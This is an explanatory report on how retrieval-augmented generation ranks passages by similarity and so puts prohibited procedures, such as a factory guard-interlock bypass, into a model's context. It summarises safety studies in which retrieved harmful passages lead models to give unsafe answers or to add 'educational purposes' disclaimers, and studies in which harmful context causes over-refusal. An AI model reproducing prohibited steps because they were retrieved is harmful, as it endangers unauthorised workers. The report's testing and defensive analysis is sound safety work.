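# Similarity ranking in retrieval-augmented generation and the exposure of models to prohibited procedures

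## How a document question-answering system chooses what its model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The name dates from May 2020, when Patrick Lewis and eleven co-authors described a system that paired a text generator with an index of Wikipedia. According to Rijo's *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation* (2026), they were addressing two weaknesses of language models: nobody could easily update what a model had learned, and nobody could trace where its answers came from. The method now underlies ChatGPT search, Google's AI Overviews and many of the assistants that companies use with their own manuals, contracts and policies.

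The fetching step usually ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question. This suits most questions, but it is hazardous when the collection contains instructions that the system must not give the user, because a request for those instructions tends to resemble them.

A hypothetical factory assistant answers employees' questions from the machine manuals. One manual includes a passage on suspending a guard interlock during authorised maintenance. A guard interlock is a device that stops a machine when its guard opens. A machine operator types that a guard keeps stopping the line and asks what to do.

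### Building the index

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program converts the manuals into clean text and cuts them into passages, which the system stores, ranks and retrieves as single units (engineers usually call them chunks). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at meaningful boundaries, such as the ends of sentences or sections, with a small overlap between neighbouring passages, and keeping headings, authorship and timestamps as metadata. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives a typical passage length of 100 to 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *From Association to Causation* (2026) describes a working system that covers 471 files of laws, internal reports, books and academic papers, and uses passages of 4,096 characters with an overlap of 512.

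Depending on where a document is split, a passage can lose important context. Rijo gives the example of a passage that reports 3% revenue growth but is meaningless because the company's name is in the previous passage. Similarly, if a sentence at the start of a chapter in a safety manual restricts a procedure to maintenance staff and the steps come two pages later, the steps may enter the index without the restriction.

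Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The 471-file system uses lists of 1,024 numbers. It averages them within each file and ranks whole files, whereas the textbook design ranks each passage separately. A database stores the lists beside the text. Many systems also keep a keyword index, commonly one based on BM25, a long-established formula for matching terms, because embeddings alone miss exact strings such as product codes or the machine numbers in a factory.

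### Scoring the passages

When the operator's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too. The retriever, the component that scores passages against a question and returns the best ones, then compares the question's list with every passage's list. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them. Writing e(q) for the embedding of the question q and e(d) for the embedding of a passage d:

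cos(q, d) = (e(q) · e(d)) / (‖e(q)‖ × ‖e(d)‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with (3, 4) for the question, (4, 3) for a passage on guard faults and (10, 0) for a passage on storing lubricant. The passages' dot products with the question are 24 and 30, so by dot product the lubricant passage would rank first, merely because its numbers are large. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of both embeddings corrects this, giving 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 for guard faults and 30 / (5 × 10) = 0.60 for lubricant.

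The retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the k highest (the top-k). Some systems also discard passages that score below a fixed threshold; *From Association to Causation* calls the combination of cosine similarity, a threshold and a top-k cut "the standard industrial practice". Others merge the list with results from the keyword index, or add a reranker, a second model that scores each candidate against the question again and trims the set. These additions change how the system judges the match between a question and a passage, but it still selects passages by that match.

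*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) describes retrieval as the "primary decision-making component" of a RAG system. The description is fair, because for each answer the model receives the top-k passages in full and nothing else from the collection. Small collections are the exception. Rijo cites guidance from the AI company Anthropic that a collection below 200,000 tokens, roughly 500 pages, can go to the model whole, without retrieval. The model then reads the interlock passage whatever the question.

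### Composing the answer

The language model that composes the answer is the writer, and all the text it receives for one answer is its context. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give a compact notation for this last step. Slightly simplified, it is

r = G(i, D_k, q)

where r is the response, G the writer, i an instruction, D_k the top-k passages and q the question. The instruction might direct the writer to answer only from the documents supplied, or allow it to add what it learned in training. A template joins the three pieces into one text, and the writer continues from there. Without retrieval the formula shrinks to r = G(i′, q), with a different instruction i′, and the writer has only its training to draw on.

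An and colleagues used English Wikipedia, split into 20,464,398 paragraphs, as the collection for their experiments, and the retriever gave the model five paragraphs per question. It ranked them with BM25, which measures similarity by shared words. The notation applies to either kind of retriever, since G receives D_k however the system selected it.

These formulas have no term for the person who asked. A designer can mention the operator's job in the instruction i, but the retriever has chosen the passages by then.

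### The interlock and the people who may suspend it

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) requires an interlocking guard to prevent the machine's hazardous functions from starting until the guard is closed, and to give a stop command whenever the guard is no longer closed. The safety code of Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC, 2023) describes the typical parts of an interlock: sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as isolators or contactors, that bring the equipment to a safe state. An interlock that keeps stopping the line may therefore be working correctly, or it may have a fault that a competent person should look at.

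A passage about suspending a safeguard can be proper in the factory's manual, and leaving it out could put the maintenance crew at risk. Under the regulation, people should be able to adjust, repair and clean machinery while it stands still. However, certain operations require a machine to run with a guard displaced or a protective device disabled, and the regulation sets protective conditions for them. Manufacturers may restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. The instructions for use must describe adjustment and maintenance operations and the protective measures for them.

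The same list of required contents includes a method for safely unblocking the machine if blockages are likely. The operator probably needs that passage. It concerns the same machine and stoppage as the interlock passage, and may be only a few pages away in the same manual.

Under official rules, whether someone may suspend a safeguard depends on their role and task. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a US workplace standard on isolating machines from their energy sources, distinguishes an "affected" employee, who operates the machine, from an "authorized" employee, who locks it out to service it. The standard applies to servicing during normal production when, among other cases, an employee has to remove or bypass a guard. An affected employee becomes an authorized one when their duties include servicing the machine. Another US rule, *Selection and use of work practices*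 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), allows only a qualified person to bypass an electrical interlock, and only temporarily while working on the equipment. The interlock must be working again once the job is done.

British rules are similar. *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* require employers to ensure that equipment carrying a specific risk is repaired, modified or maintained only by people they have specifically designated for that work. HSE's *Interlocks for drill floor machinery* (2006), a notice from the British safety regulator to operators of drilling equipment, allows an override only after a risk assessment, with all reasonable precautions, proper authorisation and a record, and for no longer than necessary. The notice is guidance for one industry and is not legally binding. It is still a useful list of the facts on which permission depends, and an operator's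 typed question may contain none of them.

The operator's question is realistic. For *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them occupational safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The problem was worst for movable guards, the kind that usually carry interlocks, which 45.4% of respondents said people defeat frequently or permanently. When asked which tasks most often prompt this, 63.3% named troubleshooting and fault clearance, which is the operator's situation. About a quarter reported an accident from a defeated safeguard in a company where they worked or which they supervised. These estimates don't establish a precise rate, because respondents chose to take part, DGUV reached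 some of them through trade fairs and social media, and the estimates for machines varied widely, but they do suggest that a question about a troublesome guard is not unusual.

### Relevant, readable and fit to reproduce

Whether a passage is relevant to the question, whether the user has the right to see it, and whether it is fit to reproduce in the answer are separate matters. An accident report on the same guard that describes a colleague's injuries is relevant to the operator's question but closed to the operator. The canteen menu is open to everyone and harmless to quote, but irrelevant. The interlock passage is relevant, and in many factories the operator could take the manual off the shelf and read it, but the assistant should not set out its steps in reply to a complaint about the line stopping.

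Similarity measures only relevance, and does so imperfectly. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) contrasts similarity with applicability, which is whether a rule's condition holds in the case at hand. For example, a procedure for authorised maintenance applies only when authorised maintenance is under way. Its embedding can be very close to that of an operator's question even when no such maintenance is under way, because cosine similarity compares the two texts without checking the condition.

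Better embeddings would not supply the other two properties. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) proves a relevant limit for guardrails, which are programs that screen what an AI agent does. Suppose an operator and a maintenance technician type the same sentence, but only the technician is authorised. A fixed rule that receives only the text gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Randomising the decision does not help, because a rule that grants authorisation with probability p is right about the technician with probability p and about the operator with probability 1 − p, which averages to one half whatever p is. The argument also applies to similarity scores, since they too are computed from text alone. The limit depends on the deciding fact being absent from the input, so it would no longer apply if the rule also received the employee's role and the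 current work permit.

*AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, observes that many company RAG systems begin as "relevance engines", when they should also establish whether the user may retrieve a document and use it for the purpose in hand. That test involves both a retrieval permission, which is ordinary access control over on whose behalf the system may search and read a passage, and a release rule, which determines whether the user may receive the passage, and in what form, for a given purpose. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call material that needs a release rule "protected knowledge", which may support an answer but which the system must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. The interlock passage, for instance, could support a useful reply telling the operator that work on the interlock belongs to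 authorised maintenance staff and that the operator should call them.

The operator considers the steps in that passage a prohibited procedure, meaning step-by-step instructions that the system must not reproduce for the person asking. For the technician with a permit, the same steps may be ordinary working instructions. Exposure occurs when a prohibited procedure enters the writer's context, and reproduction occurs when the answer contains it. Either can happen without the other, since the writer may receive the steps and leave them out, or produce them from its training without receiving them.

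### Genuine documents and a direct question

This report mainly considers a user who asks direct questions of an authentic, untampered document collection. An and colleagues chose nearly the same setting, with a carefully controlled collection and direct questions, but they assumed that the user wants an answer that violates the safety policy. The operator considered here may only want to keep the line running until the end of the shift.

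Planted documents are a different problem, in which an attacker adds false or malicious material to the collection before retrieval. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 primarily study this type of attack. Hidden instructions are commands in the retrieved text meant to steer the writer. They also differ from the interlock passage, which is honest technical writing addressed to somebody else.

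## Why similarity ranking favours the prohibited passage

The cosine score compares only the texts of the question and the passage, so it has no term for permission or harm. Kumar (2026) points out in *Relevance Is Not Permission*, a post on database access rules, that a public FAQ and a confidential board memo can have similar embeddings because they cover the same subject. A request for a procedure and the procedure itself also cover the same subject, often in the same words, so their score tends to be high.

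### A worked ranking

Suppose the factory operator's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the manual contains four passages. The numbers are invented. Every embedding has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product.

| Passage | Embedding | Dot product with the question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass procedure | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Fault codes | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.768 + 0.168 | 0.936 |
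| Warning against bypassing | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 | 0.80 |
| Reporting a fault | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 | 0.60 |

With k = 3, the writer receives the bypass procedure, the fault codes and the warning, but not the passage on reporting a fault, which may be the one the operator most needs.

Tightening the selection, as engineers often do when results are poor, makes things worse here. A cut-off of 0.95 removes everything except the bypass procedure. Reducing k to 2 drops the warning, so the procedure makes up half of what the writer receives, and with k = 1 the writer receives only the procedure. This happens because both settings remove weaker matches, and the prohibited passage is the strongest match in the manual. A smaller k would help only if enough harmless passages outranked the procedure, and there is no reason to expect that for a question about a guard that keeps stopping the line.

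### Subtracting a penalty for harm

The obvious repair is to lower the score of harmful passages:

s′ = s − λh

Here s is the similarity score, h is 1 for a passage labelled as prohibited and 0 for any other, and λ sets how heavily the label counts. The bypass procedure now scores 0.96 − λ. It falls below the fault codes once λ exceeds 0.024 and below the warning once λ exceeds 0.16, but it stays in the top three until λ exceeds 0.36, when it falls below the passage on reporting a fault. With λ = 0.3, which looks like a heavy penalty, the procedure still scores 0.66 and comes third.

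In general, λ has to exceed the gap between the prohibited passage's score and that of the k-th best harmless passage. That gap varies by question and is widest when a question closely matches the procedure and little else in the collection, so a value of λ that worked in testing can fail on the most specific requests. If h is a probability returned by a classifier, λ has to be larger. With h = 0.5 for the bypass procedure and 0 for the rest, it would have to exceed 0.72.

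Cosines range from −1 to 1, so two passages' cosines can differ by at most 2, and any λ above 2 puts every correctly labelled prohibited passage below every harmless one. But a top-k rule takes k passages no matter how low they score. If k is 5 and the manual has only these four passages, the bypass procedure comes last and the writer still receives it. The same can happen in a large collection when the system first narrows the search to one machine, one chapter, or the passages the person may read, and fewer than k harmless passages remain.

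Adding a cut-off would catch it, since a penalty above 2 drives every labelled passage below −1, which is lower than any genuine cosine. At that point the score is only a roundabout way of writing a yes-or-no rule, and it is simpler to write the rule directly:

D_k = the k best-scoring passages in { d : allowed(d, person, purpose) }

If the set in braces has fewer than k members, the writer gets fewer than k passages. Excluding a passage requires a constraint on the set, such as this one, because a score can only order passages. The constraint still depends on correct labels. An unlabelled prohibited passage keeps its score of 0.96 under the penalty and stays in the set under the constraint.

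### Warnings that end up in another passage

The warning in the example is a separate passage, so it is retrieved only if its own score is high enough. Manuals often separate warnings from steps in this way. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes four types of safety message in its account of Z535.6, a US standard for safety information in product manuals. Embedded messages apply to a particular procedure or step. Section messages apply to a whole section or to several procedures, grouped messages appear in their own section or document, and supplemental directives tell the reader to read the other messages. The standard does not require any particular type. An indexing program that splits a manual by length can therefore easily separate a procedure from a warning or an authorisation condition that governs it.

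Good practice in splitting documents tends to keep the steps of a procedure together. *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) requires all the steps to stay in one passage, with the parent headings repeated above them. This helps a technician who needs the whole procedure, and it also means a prohibited procedure is retrieved in full. A heading that restricts the work to maintenance staff would be retrieved with the steps, but a restriction elsewhere in the chapter might not be.

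Larger passages are more likely to keep a condition with its steps. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes a system whose collection includes OSHA's lockout/tagout standard and manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot. The system splits long documents at the chapters and subchapters listed in the table of contents, and divides shorter narrative documents only when they exceed 3,000 words.

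In *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) built four versions of a medical assistant that differed only in how they divided a reference text on nose surgery, and asked each one 30 common postoperative questions. Doctors rated the answers 50% accurate with the basic method, which capped passages at about 1,000 characters, and 87% with an adaptive method that followed changes of topic. In pilot runs of the adaptive method, caps below 300 words separated instructions from their timing and safety qualifiers. The adaptive method also added a short generated heading to each passage, so the boundaries may not explain the whole improvement. The test was also small and covered only one operation.

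A similar loss occurs with contracts. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) compared a model that read whole credit-card agreements with one that received eight retrieved passages of up to 900 tokens each. Accuracy was slightly lower with retrieval. The researchers inspected the errors and found that the passages sometimes lacked conditions or exceptions from elsewhere in the agreement, and the model then applied an incomplete rule.

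Some warnings lose their emphasis before the document is split, because common conversion programs discard the red text and highlighting that writers of company documents often use to mark critical requirements. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, gave models 76 real policy documents and asked which requirements the author had singled out. The answers reached an F1 score of 0.690 with a converter that preserved and labelled the formatting (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines completeness with precision). The score was 0.150 with the widely used converter Docling and 0.075 with plain text. Of the roughly 6,460 documents they scanned, 32.8% contained deliberate colour or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on an obligation. The study covered policies, not machine manuals, but a red warning in a manual would go through the same kind of converter.

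Several methods restore some of the lost context. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) builds on late chunking, in which the embedding model processes the whole document first and then averages its results within each passage, so the surrounding text influences every embedding. This changes how a passage ranks, but the writer still receives the same words. Contextual Retrieval, one of the approaches described in *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026), adds explanatory text about the document to the start of each passage. The writer could then see a restriction, but only if the added text includes it.

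Another option is to search for the missing conditions directly. *CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) adds the required conditions to each query when drafting data-sharing agreements, where a search by relevance can miss evidence for mandatory clauses. With six passages per query, the share of retrieved passages that were relevant rose from 52.7% to 56.9%, and the share of known relevant passages that were retrieved rose from 54.0% to 59.5%. In finance, however, the method found less direct support for the mandatory clauses than ordinary retrieval did. A factory could likewise search for the governing warning alongside each question, but with gains of this size it would still miss many warnings. Even finding every warning would not keep the prohibited procedure out of the retrieved passages.

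### Negation

A safety officer's question about how to avoid defeating an interlock shares its subject and most of its words with a request for a bypass procedure. Embeddings mostly reflect that overlap, even though the officer is asking for the opposite.

The standard test of whether retrievers handle negation is NevIR, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two questions, one for each document. A retriever gets credit for an item only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random guessing scores ½ × ½ = 25%. A retriever that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and scores zero, which is worse than chance.

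Most embedding models handle negation poorly. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested a wide range of them on the NevIR negation benchmark, and all but one scored between 6.5% and 22.6%. The exception, GritLM-7B, scored 39.0%, while people score 100%. Training on NevIR's own examples raised an embedding model's score to about 50%, but the improvement did not carry over to a second negation benchmark. This suggests that the model had learned the style of the examples more than the meaning of "not".

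Newer embedding models still have the problem. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 63,372 document pairs, made by using a language model to reverse one claim in each document and leave the rest unchanged. The test was how often a retriever scored the original above the edited version. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 56.0% of the pairs it retrieved and a recent Jina model in 52.2%, where 50% is chance. The two scores typically differed by about 0.01. BM25, the word-matching formula, reached 68.8%, and 83.9% where the edit was smallest. The edits were imperfect. In a sample of 120 pairs, one of two human reviewers judged that only 58% of the edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim. That may have pulled all the results towards chance, but it doesn't explain why BM25 did so much better on similar material.

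Word matching does not always solve the problem, though. TF-IDF, an older word-matching method, scored 2.0% on NevIR, where the retriever has to reverse its ranking when the question changes. In medicine, however, *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, 2026) reports better results from switching to BM25, after an embedding search for evidence contradicting a claim had almost completely failed.

*NSFL* (2026) offers a correction at scoring time. Its starting point is that an embedding model largely keeps a question's direction when someone negates it, where it ought to reverse it. The small difference that remains can be amplified:

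S_new = 2 × S(negated question, d) − S(plain question, d)

If a passage scores 0.90 for the plain question and 0.88 for the negated one, the correction gives it a new score of 0.86. This raised the proportion of NevIR pairs with both rankings right by 19% to 25%. The correction needs both versions of the question, but a user normally types only one.

When similarity ranking handles negation poorly, a safety officer's legitimate question can bring up the bypass procedure. Perfect handling of negation would fix that, but it wouldn't stop a person who asks for the procedure directly from retrieving it, because the procedure is then the right match.

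### What a reranker changes

An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately. A reranker processes them together, which is slower but lets it check whether the passage meets a condition in the question.

The improvement on negation is large. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that the best cross-encoder, a reranker that scores one question and passage at a time, reached 65.2% on NevIR, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which ranked both documents together, reached 77.3%. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested reranking in a more realistic setting, with the NevIR documents among other search results. Their first search combined embeddings with word matching and ranked the right document above the other for 52.30% of questions. When the language model Qwen3-14B graded the top 20 results from 0 to 4, this rose to 77.45%, and the share of pairs with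 both questions right rose from 10.79% to 58.99%. Most remaining errors occurred when the model gave both documents the same grade, usually the highest, and the system kept their original order.

Bian and colleagues' highest grade meant that a passage explicitly satisfied the question. The bypass procedure deserves that grade for a question about suspending an interlock. A good reranker would therefore help the safety officer, but it would also move the procedure up for the operator who asks for it. A designer could include the person's role in the reranker's input and instruct it to mark down prohibited passages, but its grades would still only set the order, which is also the weakness of the penalty λh.

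### Tests with harmful requests

The most direct evidence comes from BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common set of safety-test prompts, and had a language model without strong safeguards write a document answering each one. They cut these documents into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens and mixed them into a collection of Wikipedia passages. Then they ran the requests through two older, smaller retrievers, DPR and Contriever, and four built on large language models. For comparison, they measured how often each retriever found the answers to ordinary questions from two standard sets, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA.

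| Retriever | Correct harmful passage first | Correct harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | NaturalQuestions, correct first | TriviaQA, correct first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96% | 34.42% | 43.08% | 44.52% | 53.12% |
| Contriever | 50.19% | 71.92% | 90.77% | 40.58% | 53.09% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35% | 81.92% | 99.04% | 50.91% | 66.62% |
| NV-Embed | 59.04% | 78.46% | 97.50% | 59.61% | 72.29% |
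| Promptriever | 49.23% | 78.08% | 99.42% | 50.22% | 66.83% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69% | 78.46% | 93.85% | 62.66% | 74.65% |

A retriever returns a ranking and cannot refuse a request. LLM2Vec ranked the correct harmful passage first for 61.35% of requests, and five of the six retrievers ranked some harmful passage first for more than 90%. LLM2Vec and Promptriever build on language models that had received safety training, but the training made little difference to what they retrieved.

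BehnamGhader and colleagues report a strong correlation between retrievers' performance on harmful questions and on ordinary ones. The top-five results support this, as all four retrievers built on large language models beat both older ones on all three sets of questions. The pattern is less consistent when only the first-ranked passage counts. On harmful requests, Promptriever then scored slightly below Contriever, and BGE-en-icl, the best on ordinary questions, came third. Six retrievers are too few to say how close the relationship is, but its general direction is unsurprising. The similarity score has no term for harm, so finding a prohibited procedure is the same task as finding a recipe.

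The researchers also tested more detailed queries by generating ten different passages for each of 50 of the harmful requests and writing a specific query for every passage. Promptriever gave the intended passage an average rank of 2.09, where 0 is the top rank. In a factory, a query that names the machine and the model of its guard could similarly lead the retriever to the exact procedure.

These percentages do not estimate how often a company's assistant would expose its writer to a prohibited procedure. A machine wrote the harmful passages, and BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that retrievers may favour machine-written text. Each document was also a direct answer to one of the test requests, which probably made it an easier match than a page of a real manual. The figures above 90% are especially hard to transfer to a company's assistant because Wikipedia contains little that competes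 with a step-by-step answer to a harmful request, whereas a machine manual is full of harmless passages about the same guard.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of newer retrievers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a more recent benchmark with 987 harmful questions, gives the documents directly to the model that writes the answer, because a poor retriever might miss the unsafe document and make the whole system look safer than it is. By the same reasoning, a company that upgrades its retriever could increase the model's exposure to unsafe documents without changing its document collection.

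BehnamGhader and colleagues also gave three language models up to ten passages per request, retrieved with NV-Embed. All three gave more harmful answers than they did without the passages. With ten passages, an automatic safety classifier flagged 67.12% of the answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that even web pages warning against an act could make models more willing to help with it if the pages were relevant to the request.

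## What the writer does with the passages it is given

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests, so a writer with the interlock passage in its context might still leave out the steps. But developers typically do this training without retrieval, as She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) note in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle*. In a RAG system, the question comes with pages of text and usually an instruction to base the answer on them, so a refusal also goes against that instruction.

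BehnamGhader and colleagues found that small models with safety training readily used harmful passages, but a machine had written those passages to answer the test requests. Two larger tests used Wikipedia articles, which are closer to the legitimate reference material in a company's collection.

### Unsafe answers after safe paragraphs

An and colleagues published the first large test in April 2025. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. The models generally gave unsafe answers more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without them and 9.2% with them.

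A safety classifier marked only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs as unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time after an unsafe set and 7.9% of the time after a safe one. But 81.8% of its unsafe answers followed safe sets, because safe sets were much more common. Out of 1,000 questions, about 53 would come with an unsafe set and lead to about 17 unsafe answers (53 × 0.315), while the other 947 would come with a safe set and lead to about 75 (947 × 0.079).

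The 81.8% therefore depends on the collection. If half the sets had been unsafe and the two rates had stayed the same, about four-fifths of the unsafe answers would have followed unsafe sets. In a factory's collection, half the sets retrieved for questions about guards could easily be unsafe, since the interlock passage ranks near the top for so many of those questions.

An and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the increase from 0.3% to 7.9% after safe paragraphs. The writer may turn harmless information to a harmful purpose, for example by reading a description of how a guard's sensor works and figuring out how to defeat the sensor. Or it may add harmful content learned in training that is not in the paragraphs.

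Another possibility is that some of the "safe" paragraphs were useful to the person asking. The researchers had to judge documents with a classifier trained on models' answers, which may misclassify a dry technical description as harmless. Nawal and colleagues later ran a similar classifier, Llama Guard 3, on web pages that GPT-4 had rated as directly fulfilling a harmful request, and it flagged only 39.4% of them.

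### When the passages contain the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench*, which two researchers at the University of Ottawa published in September 2026, avoids much of this difficulty by choosing the documents in advance. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and write harmful questions that the articles answer. They then selected 346 questions across 20 categories, from fraud to explosives and self-harm, and put each one to five open models under four conditions:

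- no passages
- one article that contains the answer
- usually three articles on the same subject that do not contain the answer
- usually three articles on unrelated subjects, such as birds or gardening

Each article was cut off at about 12,000 characters, and models that received articles were instructed to answer only from them. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged that the answer-bearing articles fully answered 57.8% of the questions and partly answered the rest, and that the on-topic articles answered none.

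Claude Opus 4.7 then compared each response with a reference answer. A response counted as accurate if it conveyed at least one specific item or workable method from the reference, even if it also included warnings. Two people who checked 100 of these decisions agreed with 95% and 96% of them. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 ordinary questions from MIRAGE, an existing benchmark of RAG ability.

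| Model | Ordinary, no passages | Ordinary, answer present | Harmful, no passages | Harmful, answer present | Harmful, on-topic only | Harmful, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
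| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

The fourth column is the closest match to the factory assistant, whose collection contains the prohibited procedure. When the passages included the answer, all five models gave it far more often than they did without passages. Even the two most cautious, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B, gave it about 41% of the time. Ministral-3-8B was slightly more accurate on harmful questions than on ordinary ones, although the two sets differ too much for a close comparison.

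Part of the increase comes from added knowledge rather than a loss of caution. Without passages, a model may fail to give a harmful answer because it refuses or because it does not know the steps, and an article supplies the steps. A company worried about reproduction has little reason to care why the model would otherwise have failed to answer, since the steps reach the operator either way.

Llama and Phi answered 87.8% and 91.9% of the ordinary questions correctly when the answer was present, so their low scores for harmful answers were not due to an inability to use the articles. A model with that weakness would look safe in a RAG system because it would miss the harmful material along with everything else. Llama and Phi could use the articles and often declined to. The researchers had expected the models that were best at ordinary questions to reproduce the most harmful answers. The correlation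 was instead negative (r = −0.70), though with only five models that could easily be chance.

### Refusing on principle and refusing for lack of information

A model can decline because the request is harmful or because it cannot find the answer in the passages. Many safety tests count both as refusals. *RAG-Safety-Bench* separates them by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the reason for each refusal.

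Phi-4-14B gave both kinds of refusal to the same question about causing fatal car accidents. Without passages, it declined because the request was dangerous and suggested contacting organisations that could help. With unrelated articles, it apologised and said that the documents were about gardening and plant management. Across the five models, refusals for lack of information generally became more common when the articles were merely on-topic, and more common still when they were unrelated. These refusals account for part of the very low figures in the table's last column.

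Only the refusal on principle is likely to persist when the collection changes. If the factory tests its assistant before anyone has added the maintenance manual, the assistant answers the operator's question about the interlock by saying that the documents do not cover it, and the tester records a pass. Once the manual is in the index, the assistant no longer has that reason to refuse. For the test to be useful, the tester has to put the prohibited procedure in the writer's context and then ask for it.

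The labels are less reliable than the accuracy scores. Two people each checked 100 of them and agreed with about 85%. Nearly all the disagreements were over responses that opened like a refusal but then gave an answer, for example an apology for the lack of documents followed by "general insights". Counting refusals by looking for an apology in the first line would mislabel these responses too.

A designer also can't count on a model to decline when its documents are inadequate. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *RefusalBench* that even frontier models struggle to recognise when the retrieved text is too flawed to support an answer. In the factory's case, if a program removes the interlock passage and leaves the rest, the writer may fill in the missing information.

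Passages can also cause the opposite error. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) is about models refusing harmless questions because some of the retrieved text is harmful. In the factory, the interlock passage could lead the writer to refuse to help a technician who only wants to know how to clean the guard. Making the writer more cautious could therefore protect the operator but keep the technician from getting an answer.

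### How far the safety judges disagree

Accuracy measures only whether the response contains the reference answer, so the Ottawa researchers assessed harm separately with three automated judges, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. They counted a response as unsafe when at least two judges flagged it. For every model, the share of responses judged unsafe was highest when the answer was present, but it was lower than the accuracy rate.

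The researchers found two main groups among the responses that were accurate but not rated harmful. In the first, the judges had probably missed the harm, typically in descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. In the second, the model had given the information but added that it was for educational purposes only. The factory's assistant would still be reproducing the bypass steps if it gave them to the operator "for training purposes".

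The judges also disagreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

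Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of all responses and ShieldGemma 16.9%, so by chance alone they would agree on about 74%, mostly by both passing a response. A kappa of 0.47 therefore means that they agreed on about 86%, but of the responses that at least one of them flagged, both flagged fewer than two in five.

Much of the disagreement depends on the subject. The percentages below are the shares of responses each judge flagged, averaged over all models and conditions.

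| Category | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, which probably explains why it passed nearly every response about fraud. The interlock procedure could also pass, since it reads like ordinary maintenance writing. A factory would do better to check whether the answer contains the procedure's steps, as the accuracy measure does, than to use a general-purpose judge to rate whether the answer is harmful.

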